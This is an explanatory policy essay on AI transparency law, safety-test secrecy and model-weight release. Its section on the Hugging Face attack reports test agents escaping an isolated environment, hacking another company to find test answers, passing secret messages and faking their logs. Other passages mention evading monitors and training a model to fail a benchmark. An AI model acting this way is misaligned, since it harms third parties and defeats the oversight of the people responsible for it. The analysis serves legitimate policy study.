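Large developers must follow their own frameworks, and no frontier developer, large or small, may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. Because companies write the frameworks that the state enforces, they have a reason to keep them vague.

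### What developers may redact

A developer may black out passages when "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Under the codified clause, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the developer must also describe the "character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the full text for five years.

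Suppose a company tests whether its model can help someone grow a dangerous virus. In its report, it might black out the strain and the laboratory steps, and write that it has removed experimental details because they could help someone make a weapon. Readers would know what kind of material was missing and why, and could ask whether the reason made sense. If the company cited trade secrets instead, readers would know that it was protecting its business.

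Companies must explain their redactions only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This limit is reasonable, because disclosing that a method for defeating a particular safeguard has been removed could create an attention hazard by showing attackers where to look. But it also means that companies can explain least about the redactions that outsiders would find hardest to assess.

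The law does not require the company to send the state the unredacted text. The attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but would first need reason to suspect the redaction was improper.

### What only the state sees

The Office of Emergency Services, which also handles California's earthquakes and wildfires, receives the most sensitive reports. Developers must tell it about four kinds of critical safety incident:

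- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents.

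The reports on incidents and internal use are exempt from California's public records law. The state constitution requires legislators to justify such an exemption, and they said that publishing some of the reports' contents could endanger people or hamper the response to an incident.

This is close to the second-order publicity that Thompson proposed. An elected legislature decided openly which documents to keep secret, who would hold them and why, but it set no end date for the exemption.

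The yearly report is supposed to give the public's representatives some information about incidents, but the first one is not due until 2027, and it may not contain much. Only a few companies train models this large, so if two of them report one incident each, the office will struggle to describe what happened without revealing which companies were involved.

Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries on internal use. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find such limits in state laws confusing. They argue that those summaries may be the most likely source of information that matters to national security, and that a state agency can do little with that information alone.

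### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

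Under that chapter, a company writes a general framework for managing risk and a separate report on each model. The model report explains the risks the company looked for, how it tested for them, what safeguards it added and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing other models.

The company gives both documents in full to the Commission's AI Office, unless national security law prevents it. It has to publish summaries of them only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summaries may leave out anything that would weaken the company's safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but the summary of a model report must still describe the test results and safeguards in general terms.

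A European official can compare a company's public summary with its full report and see what the company left out, while a Californian official normally reads the same redacted document as the public. The public generally gets more information under California's law, which requires publication in every case and makes companies explain their omissions. Even European readers may therefore learn more from documents written for California than from those written for the EU.

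The AI Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025. The Act lets the Commission enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code also asks signatories to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, but it isn't clear which incidents count. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason.

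New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 and defines critical safety incidents in the same words. It also requires confidential quarterly summaries on internal use. The main differences, noted in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, are that developers have 72 hours to report an incident and that the Act does not protect whistleblowers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, described in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but Congress has not.

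### The reasoning behind California's law

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics to work out what the state should do instead. They produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the legislature cites in the opening section of SB 53. One of the report's historical examples is the tobacco industry, whose companies knew a great deal about the harm from smoking and kept that knowledge from the public. For AI, the report recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies decide how to manage the risks but must show what they are doing, and others have the means to check.

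The California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommends more transparency in areas where outsiders know too little: how companies acquire training data, what safety and security practices they follow, how they test models before release, and what effects the models have afterwards. SB 53 covers safety, security and testing, but not training data.

Most of this information concerns a company's conduct. A company can say whether it tested a model's ability to help with biological weapons, who ran the tests, whether the model reached the danger threshold and what the company did next, and none of that would help anyone make a weapon. Security practices are harder to disclose safely, because a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights would also help someone steal them. SB 53 therefore requires companies to describe their security practices but lets them redact whatever would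 compromise their cybersecurity.

The approach depends on legislators learning from what is published. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, warns that legislators who act too early may lock bad policies into law, while those who wait may expose society to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later laws will need. On that view, making any single model safer matters less than helping the state learn enough to regulate the next ones.

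Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions", when it should require proof that the safeguards work. This is too harsh in one respect, because the transparency report must cover test results as well as plans, although the law sets no minimum standard for the tests.

### Models that companies use internally

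A company often uses a model internally for weeks or months before anyone outside can try it. The model may write code, run experiments and generate training data for its successors, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public version will have. Someone who reads only the report published at release learns about the risks of this internal use late, or never if the company does not release the model.

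Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list of questions for developers to answer about such models every 90 days, or sooner if something significant changes. The list covers capabilities, uses, safeguards and internal rules. They would start with four of the questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and how does it plan to respond?
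- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The public would get a short general report, with redactions where necessary. Regulators and trusted outside evaluators would get the details.

Charnock and colleagues consider what harm each answer on the list could do. Explaining how a company trains a model to behave well will rarely expose a weakness. Describing the monitors meant to catch a misbehaving model might, because a person or the model itself could use the description to evade them. Disclosing how much computing power a company devotes to internal research carries a different risk. If rivals learn that a company has suddenly shifted its computers to automated AI research, they may feel they have to do the same, which is the effect on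 the race that worried Bostrom. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish approximate figures or give the exact ones only to regulators. Companies could release some other facts, such as how an internal model relates to the public ones, after a short delay.

Another worry is that a company that has to publish any faults it finds in its own practices may decide not to look very hard for them. Charnock and colleagues take this worry from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and suggest letting outsiders review a company's practices in confidence.

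Confidential reporting spares companies embarrassment, but they may still have other reasons to avoid looking for risks. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company required to report only when it assesses risk can avoid reporting by assessing less, unless a rule sets a minimum for the assessment. SB 53 has this problem because it requires quarterly summaries of "any assessment" of the risks from internal use, so a company that has assessed little has little to summarise. A framework that promised regular assessments would close the gap, because skipping them would break the law, but the company decides what its framework promises. A legal minimum would work better than secrecy here, since a company that must carry out the assessment anyway gains nothing by ignoring the problem.

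Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders can't easily check what a company writes about models they have never seen, which is the proposal's main weakness. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, because the reports could be used against them later. That seems optimistic when the truth would delay an important model and might never come out.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

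The first public accusation under SB 53 was against OpenAI and drew on the company's published framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, which it treated as "high" risk in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels and lists the safeguards required at each level.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the two documents. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release, and that this broke the law. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for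 long periods, which it did not think this model could do.

OpenAI had redacted nothing in the framework, so readers could see the threshold, the promised safeguards and the company's view of the model. But the rule was unclear, and both sides could cite the same sentence. OpenAI's defence also depended on evidence about how long the model could work unaided, which readers did not have. The Midas Project could make its accusation without hazardous information, but settling the matter would probably require internal test results, and only the attorney general can bring a case.

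The law worked here in that a small organisation could hold a large company to its own promise. Before 2026, OpenAI would have faced no legal consequences under SB 53 for breaking such a promise. Companies may also learn from the episode to write their promises more loosely.

### The attack on Hugging Face

That summer, a much more serious event fell outside the law's reporting rules. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several AI agents, including some built on an unreleased model, in an environment isolated from the internet. The agents found an unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later.

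At a hearing in the state assembly on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, and nobody had died or been injured. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought the greater risk would be the hardest element to establish. They also noted that nobody outside OpenAI could yet tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

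Late in August METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where agents left one another secret messages, that 700 had joined the attack, and that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks a lot like deception, but it came to light through an investigation that no law required, after the state had said that OpenAI did not have to report. Arnold and Llerena object to this ordering in general, because incident reports are meant to produce the facts that an official needs to judge how serious an incident was.

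A company can also limit what the public learns without redacting anything, as OpenAI did in this investigation. It restricted the investigators to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. At its request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards and response had worked. The investigators stated these limits in their report, so readers know which questions went unanswered, but not why OpenAI wanted them left out. The company did not respond to Mission Local's request for comment. SB 53's duty to justify redactions did not apply because the law had not required the report.

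The Office of Emergency Services defended its reading, telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. Excluding some breaches is reasonable as a general rule, since an office that receives hundreds of trivial reports may miss the important one. The defense is much less convincing for an attack in which AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. The attorney general has since opened an investigation into the attack. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, has called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

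### How much companies disclose

Two studies from December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, measured what companies were already disclosing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

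A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent. The gap between the combined best practices and the median company was widest in governance (who makes the decisions and who checks them), where the best practices would score 75 per cent and the median company scored 20. Appointing a senior risk officer or an internal auditor requires no new science, so the difficulty of the subject is unlikely to explain this gap.

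Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. British nuclear regulators published numerical limits that anyone could dispute, but the AI companies mostly used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how they would measure them. Many frameworks promised only that the company "may consider" pausing development, or would do so "as appropriate". Some companies had also weakened their commitments without explaining why, which SB 53 now forbids large developers to do.

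A low score does not prove that a company is careless, because Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Their standard also came from earlier work by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, and others might weight the criteria differently. But whoever does the scoring, a framework with no measurable threshold is a poor basis for a law that punishes companies for breaking their frameworks.

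The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, covered a wider range of subjects, including training data, computing power and how people use the models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New criteria and the addition of companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's result shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. However, IBM's models are not among the most powerful, so it probably has fewer dangerous details to protect.

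### Does redaction hide weak practice?

Critics of the current rules suspect that companies will use the right to redact to hide poor safety work. The wording of SB 53 partly supports this suspicion. The company decides what it needs to remove, trade secrets count as a reason, and no official routinely sees the full text. A company that had tested its model badly could redact its testing method, cite public safety, and appear responsible.

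Defenders of redaction can reply that some details would help attackers, and that the law requires a company to give a reason for its redactions and keep the original, and penalizes it if it misleads the public. A company that could not redact anything might write less down. Companies may also be franker in a confidential report than in one that journalists will read, which is part of the case for sending the details to a regulator.

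So far the evidence suggests that redaction is a smaller problem than vagueness. The weaknesses that Stelling and colleagues found were in public text, as was the sentence at the centre of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. A company does not need to redact a threshold it never defined. Redaction could become a bigger problem if California makes companies write more precise frameworks, because they would then have more to hide.

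The best answer to the critics is probably to give the state the unredacted version, as the AI Office receives it. An official could then check that a passage removed for public safety contains something dangerous. This would create another copy that someone could steal, and the official would have to understand the material. But California already trusts the Office of Emergency Services with reports on incidents and internal use, which may be just as sensitive.

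California may go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises recommendations that Newsom's office published in November 2026. The state would set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident, and the state could order them to shut a model down in an emergency. Newsom has already signed two bills to support independent checking. SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. The other proposals are still only recommendations, and for now large developers in California write their own safety standards.

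## Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities

California lets a company publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk and keep the tests private. How much the public loses depends on what the tests contain. A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could give serious help with something like carrying out a biological attack or breaking into a computer network. Most of the hazardous material is in the tasks the model is given. The rest of the test consists of a way of getting the model to do its best at those tasks, a comparison with people, a score, and someone's judgement about what the score means.

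### The parts of a test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company published with the model in September, describes how Anthropic assessed whether the model had passed either of two thresholds. A model passes the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It passes the second if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new one.

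Some of the tasks were questions with fixed answers. Others were long exercises in which specialists in biological and chemical defence tried to work out a catastrophic scenario with the model's help. The case for secrecy is clearest here, because a list of the hardest steps in a weapons project, with good answers, would be a serious attention hazard. But readers who see only the scores cannot tell whether the tasks resemble real weapons work or whether they are graded correctly. Anthropic now doubts one of its own tests, a DNA-design exercise, because the automatic grader may reject sound designs and pass ones that would not work biologically, and it plans to drop the test.

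Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. A model that refuses dangerous requests can score badly on a test even if it is able to answer the questions. SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, found that an older model, Claude Opus 4, refused more than 90 per cent of the questions in a test on dangerous human pathogens. Anthropic therefore ran many of its tests on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards removed, and gave the human testers web search and research tools to use with it.

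Testers can safely publish how much time and which tools they allowed, and outsiders can use those details, though a detailed recipe for making a model better at weapons tasks would be dangerous to publish. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's chemical and biological findings, looked at a task on designing RNA sequences. People had two to three hours for the task, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), which would cost about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, so the test may have understated what the model could do, a concern they could raise only because Anthropic had published the budget.

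Comparisons with people are even safer to publish, and scores are hard to interpret without them. They can also show how unreliable the evidence is. For example, two of the three chemistry experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 thought its help was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's. The third gave it zero, which meant it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search.

Publishing scores creates a small attention hazard, since a malicious reader could use a table of the models with the most knowledge of viruses to choose which ones to try. SecureBio publishes such a table anyway, on a public dashboard that covers nine companies and more than three years. That seems the right choice, because a determined attacker could identify the most capable models by trying them, while a legislator has hardly any other way to see how fast models are improving.

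In its judgement of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it was hard to be sure whether the model had passed the first threshold, and treated it as though it had. It decided that the model had not passed the second, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. This reasoning is of almost no use to an attacker, and critics can dispute it without seeing the test tasks. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the newer model had not passed the second threshold but asked what higher score would have changed the answer. The question is fair, and it points to a vagueness that information hazards do not explain and that Stelling and colleagues also found in companies' safety frameworks.

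### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known biological test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three publicly described biology tests that AI companies use most.

Each question in SecureBio's test describes a problem in a virology laboratory, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the organisation recruited virologists, many through a scientific conference. Of these, 68 contributed more than 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then discarded questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, leaving 322, of which 221 included an image.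 It had also excluded a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous, so even the people who run the test do not see that material.

In the multiple-choice format, each question lists four to ten statements. An answer counts as correct only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one. Someone choosing at random among all possible combinations would, on average, answer correctly once in 16 attempts on a question with four statements and once in 1,024 on a question with ten.

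On a virology test, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions chosen to match their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8 per cent on the whole test and beat 94 per cent of the experts on the questions each had answered. The first model to beat the median expert was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, so the public had access to this ability for more than a year before anyone had a test that could show it. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, which announced the results, gave this as a reason for stricter testing before release.

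The comparison may understate how well virologists handle such problems in practice, because they would normally ask colleagues about a failed experiment. Each answer key records the consensus of a few specialists, and SecureBio suspects that models do well because they have absorbed the consensus of the whole field. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy made a $37,000 grant, *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, for a study of how experts do on the test as a group. SecureBio also stresses that the test does not measure danger directly, because laboratories use all the techniques in it every day for beneficial research.

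The full set of questions is not public, although companies share it. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic as saying that companies share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The questions are meant to have no answers on the web, so publishing them with their answers would soon spoil the test. The answer key could also help people who want to cause harm, because the questions cover the points at which virologists expect someone without experienced guidance to get stuck. This second reason is weaker because SecureBio already left out the most dangerous material. Still, expert solutions to several hundred such problems may together be more useful to a novice than any one of them.

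Models have improved since, though the scores below come from slightly different versions of the test:

| Model | Reported | Questions used | Model's score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2025 | All 322 | 43.8% | 22.1% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | 2026 | All 322 | 52.0% | 22.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Anthropic's updated version, with images | 58% | 22.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | November 2026 | 107 text-only questions from the second version | 56.4% | 21.1% |

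SecureBio counts GPT-5.5 as the second model to outscore every expert who had taken the test. The GLM-5.2 result comes from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compared the company's new model, Beam, with 12 others. All 13 are open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Beam scored 52 per cent. Reflection AI used the second version of the test but left out the questions that needed images. SecureBio released that version, which has 279 questions, in July 2026.

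A high score on a written test does not show that a model would help a novice in practice. Reflection AI also ran a trial with 20 people to test whether Beam gave novices more help than a rival open model, Kimi K3, in planning a biological weapon. The trial involved no laboratory work, and the company says the results were not statistically significant.

The written tests are also becoming less informative. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in such tests no longer reveal much about what new models can do that old ones could not. A harder group of tasks still does, and recent gains have been concentrated there.

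### WMDP, a public test

In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues published 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, which anyone can download. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), an important motive for publishing them was that existing tests were private and narrow, so most researchers could not study the risk or work on reducing it.

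The questions are proxies that cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need. The developers filtered out sensitive material before publication, so a university researcher can read every question, challenge an answer and repeat someone else's result. Li and colleagues also used the set to test unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it does badly on hazardous subjects but keeps its other abilities. Other researchers can compare their own unlearning methods on the same questions.

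WMDP provides only indirect evidence of dangerous capabilities, because a model that knows the background to a dangerous technique may still be unable to guide anyone through it. Publishing the questions also lets developers distort the results in either direction. If the questions end up in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memorization. A developer that wanted its model to look safe could train it to fail these 3,668 questions while leaving the underlying knowledge largely intact. WMDP is useful for research on safety methods, but a regulator deciding about a particular model has good reason to use questions the developer has never seen.

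### A classifier built on classified knowledge

Much of the relevant biology is in published journals, but American law treats most information about nuclear weapons design as classified, no matter who works it out. An AI company therefore cannot simply hire experts to write questions and answers to test whether its chatbot would help someone build a nuclear bomb.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, has the knowledge. Its experts began testing Claude models in 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the agency to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. The classifier is a safeguard, not a capability test, but checking that it works raises the same difficulty.

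The agency listed signs that distinguish an interest in building weapons from an interest in nuclear power, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of classification that Anthropic's engineers were allowed to see. The engineers used the list to build the classifier without learning the secrets behind it. They tested the classifier on several hundred invented conversations.

Anthropic reported an accuracy of 96 per cent in this preliminary test. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous conversations, missing about one in 19, and raised no false alarms. But even if a classifier passes all 100 harmless conversations in a test, its true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3 per cent (at that rate, it would pass all 100 about one time in 20). Nearly all chatbot conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, so even a rate of 1 per cent could produce far more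 false alarms than correct ones. When Anthropic began using the classifier on real conversations, it wrongly flagged some about news from the Middle East.

No single party can check the whole arrangement. The agency can judge whether its list contains the right signs, and Anthropic can count the errors in its users' conversations. Outsiders have neither the list nor the test conversations, so they cannot verify the 96 per cent figure. Members of Congress with the right clearance could at least question the agency about its part.

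This works fairly well because one government agency has nearly all the expertise and has kept such secrets for decades. It would be hard to copy in biology, where thousands of researchers in many countries hold the knowledge and no single office could say at what point that knowledge becomes dangerous.

### What government testers publish

The UK AI Security Institute tests models from several companies, often before release. It said in 2024 that it would publish only some of its results, and that it would keep the details of its methods confidential to stop developers from gaming the tests. Its testing software, Inspect, is free, and Reflection AI used it for its biology tests. Outsiders who use Inspect have to supply their own questions for the sensitive subjects.

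In 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release. The institute uses two "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the institute's announcement in May that a newer version of the model had completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. No model had completed the second range before.

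The number of attempts is valuable because it shows how uncertain the success rate is. Three successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so readers can see that the model is able to complete the range but not how reliably. They cannot repeat the test without the simulated network. Some sceptics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos Preview could do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relates that they pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on various cyber tests. They needed published scores to make that argument, but did not need details of any attack.

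The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. The best American models did better on almost all of the 19 tests, which included public tests and private ones that the center had built with universities and other federal agencies. Anyone could rerun the public tests, but readers had to trust the center on the private ones. Its duties include supporting the American AI industry, which had an obvious interest in the results.

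The centre also tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and the public often learns the results from the company. OpenAI disclosed in September 2025 that the centre had discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and said it had fixed them within one business day. Such coordinated disclosure is normal for security flaws, but it works less well for a finding that a model is dangerously capable, since the company may have no quick remedy and a strong incentive to understate the result. A government tester that relies on companies for access may also hesitate to contradict them.

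### Replication, leaks and hazards

Scientists normally trust a measurement because others can repeat it and find its mistakes, which is much harder when the test is secret. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, calls for precise and repeatable measurements of AI risk. It also calls for testers to keep their materials secure so that developers cannot game the tests.

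Mistakes and oddities occur in these tests. When SecureBio ran the Virology Capabilities Test, it found a few questions on which AI models consistently gave a different answer from the experts. Either the models or the experts may have been wrong, and only people who can read the questions can tell which.

Small changes in how testers run a test can also affect the results. With its old version of the virology test, Anthropic scored Claude Opus 5 at 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 at 0.56. With the updated version, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful. It is probably right, but that means a gap of three or four points between two models shouldn't be given much weight. Reflection AI found that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, and the scoring software treated those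 answers as missing until the company corrected for it. Details like these are harmless to disclose, and a second team needs them to get the same result.

The replies to the objection are that published questions leak into training data and that some tasks are hazardous in themselves. Both are sound, but they justify different amounts of secrecy. Leakage matters only while a test is in use. Once testers retire a question because every new model gets it right, they could publish it, as examination boards publish old papers. Outsiders could then look for errors in past results. A hazardous question may have to stay secret for much longer. An organisation that withholds a test should say which reason applies to each part, much as California requires companies to justify their redactions.

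Testers can also publish part of a hazardous result. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a request and then gave some of the answer anyway. Its report quoted an example but replaced the dangerous aim and the correct answers with descriptions in brackets. Readers could see the fault without learning what the tester had asked for.

A test can sometimes be replicated without being published. SecureBio, Anthropic and Reflection AI have all run versions of the virology test, and agreement between their results would be some evidence that the results are reliable. But SecureBio made the test, and the other two were grading their own models. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic let outside researchers test the model for risks from autonomous behaviour, but it disclosed no such check of its chemical and biological findings. *Review of the CB risk determination* agreed, on the public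 evidence, that the model had probably not passed the second threshold, but called the lack of an outside check "highly concerning". It asked Anthropic to give an independent assessor all the unpublished data and let that assessor publish a conclusion, as SecureBio had recently done for one of the company's risk reports.

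## Releasing model weights

If a developer misjudges a test of a model it hosts, it can still add a safeguard or withdraw the model, but it can't do either once people have downloaded the weights. Developers have argued since 2019 about when to publish weights.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights). GPT-2 was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and on familiar subjects it wrote something reasonable about half the time. OpenAI worried that people could use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a technical paper and a version less than a tenth of the size, but withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code.

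The company knew that some researchers could reproduce its results. It said that withholding the weights would limit how many organisations did so at first and give everyone else more time to discuss the consequences. In May it settled on what it called staged release, publishing larger and larger versions and studying the effects of each before publishing the next. It also shared the two largest versions early with selected partners.

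| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Evidence that OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Sample texts and scores on language tests |
| May | 355 million | Outputs from all four sizes, for research on detecting machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | Early results from partners, and news that more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Further results from partners, and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

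Researchers at Cornell University found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from the New York Times. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure overstates the quality of the raw output. In a later survey, readers gave the largest GPT-2 model 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the next largest 6.72. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the largest model.

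A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that GPT-2 could be misused by retraining it to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. But after nine months OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", only some talk of using the model for spam and phishing. OpenAI's detection program detected about 95 per cent of the largest model's text, short of the accuracy of at least 99.9 per cent that OpenAI had estimated a working system would need. OpenAI published the program anyway, and admitted that this would help forgers evade it.

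The two Brown University students published their copy of the full-sized model between the August and November releases. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that neither student had worked on language models before and that the training used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The students adapted the code of Grover, a similar model. They thought such models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text.

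Many academic researchers thought that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had kept it secret for publicity. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, took the decision about releasing it more seriously. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release the model. The day after the announcement, he estimated that building a copy would cost between $50,000 and $100,000 and take at least a couple of months, so a delay would give people time to prepare. But a foreign government planning a serious disinformation campaign could easily find $100,000, while the small organisations that might defend against it could not.

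The lack of visible misuse did not settle the argument between critics, who could say the model had been harmless all along, and defenders, who could say the delay had worked. OpenAI could not see everything people did with the smaller versions, and a competent propagandist would not have disclosed using them. Still, the delay had few drawbacks. It gave researchers several months to study detection and led at least two other groups to hold back their own largest models. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) defended the gaps between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits while model sizes increased.

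Staged release also depends on keeping the weights secure until the developer publishes them. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that someone leaked the weights 12 days into this stage. That left little time to study the system's social effects, since serious research on them usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

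### The US consultation on open weights

By 2023 Meta, Mistral and other companies were publishing the weights of far more capable models. That October, President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the president, to ask the public what the government should do about such models. The NTIA asked 52 questions and took comments from 20 February to 27 March 2024.

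*Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025) counted 326 distinct responses. Individuals sent 241 of these, including 81 anonymous ones. The rest included 30 from companies, 25 from think tanks and research groups, 17 from non-profits and 9 from trade associations. Most of those who identified themselves had a direct stake in the outcome, and hardly any wrote simply as consumers.

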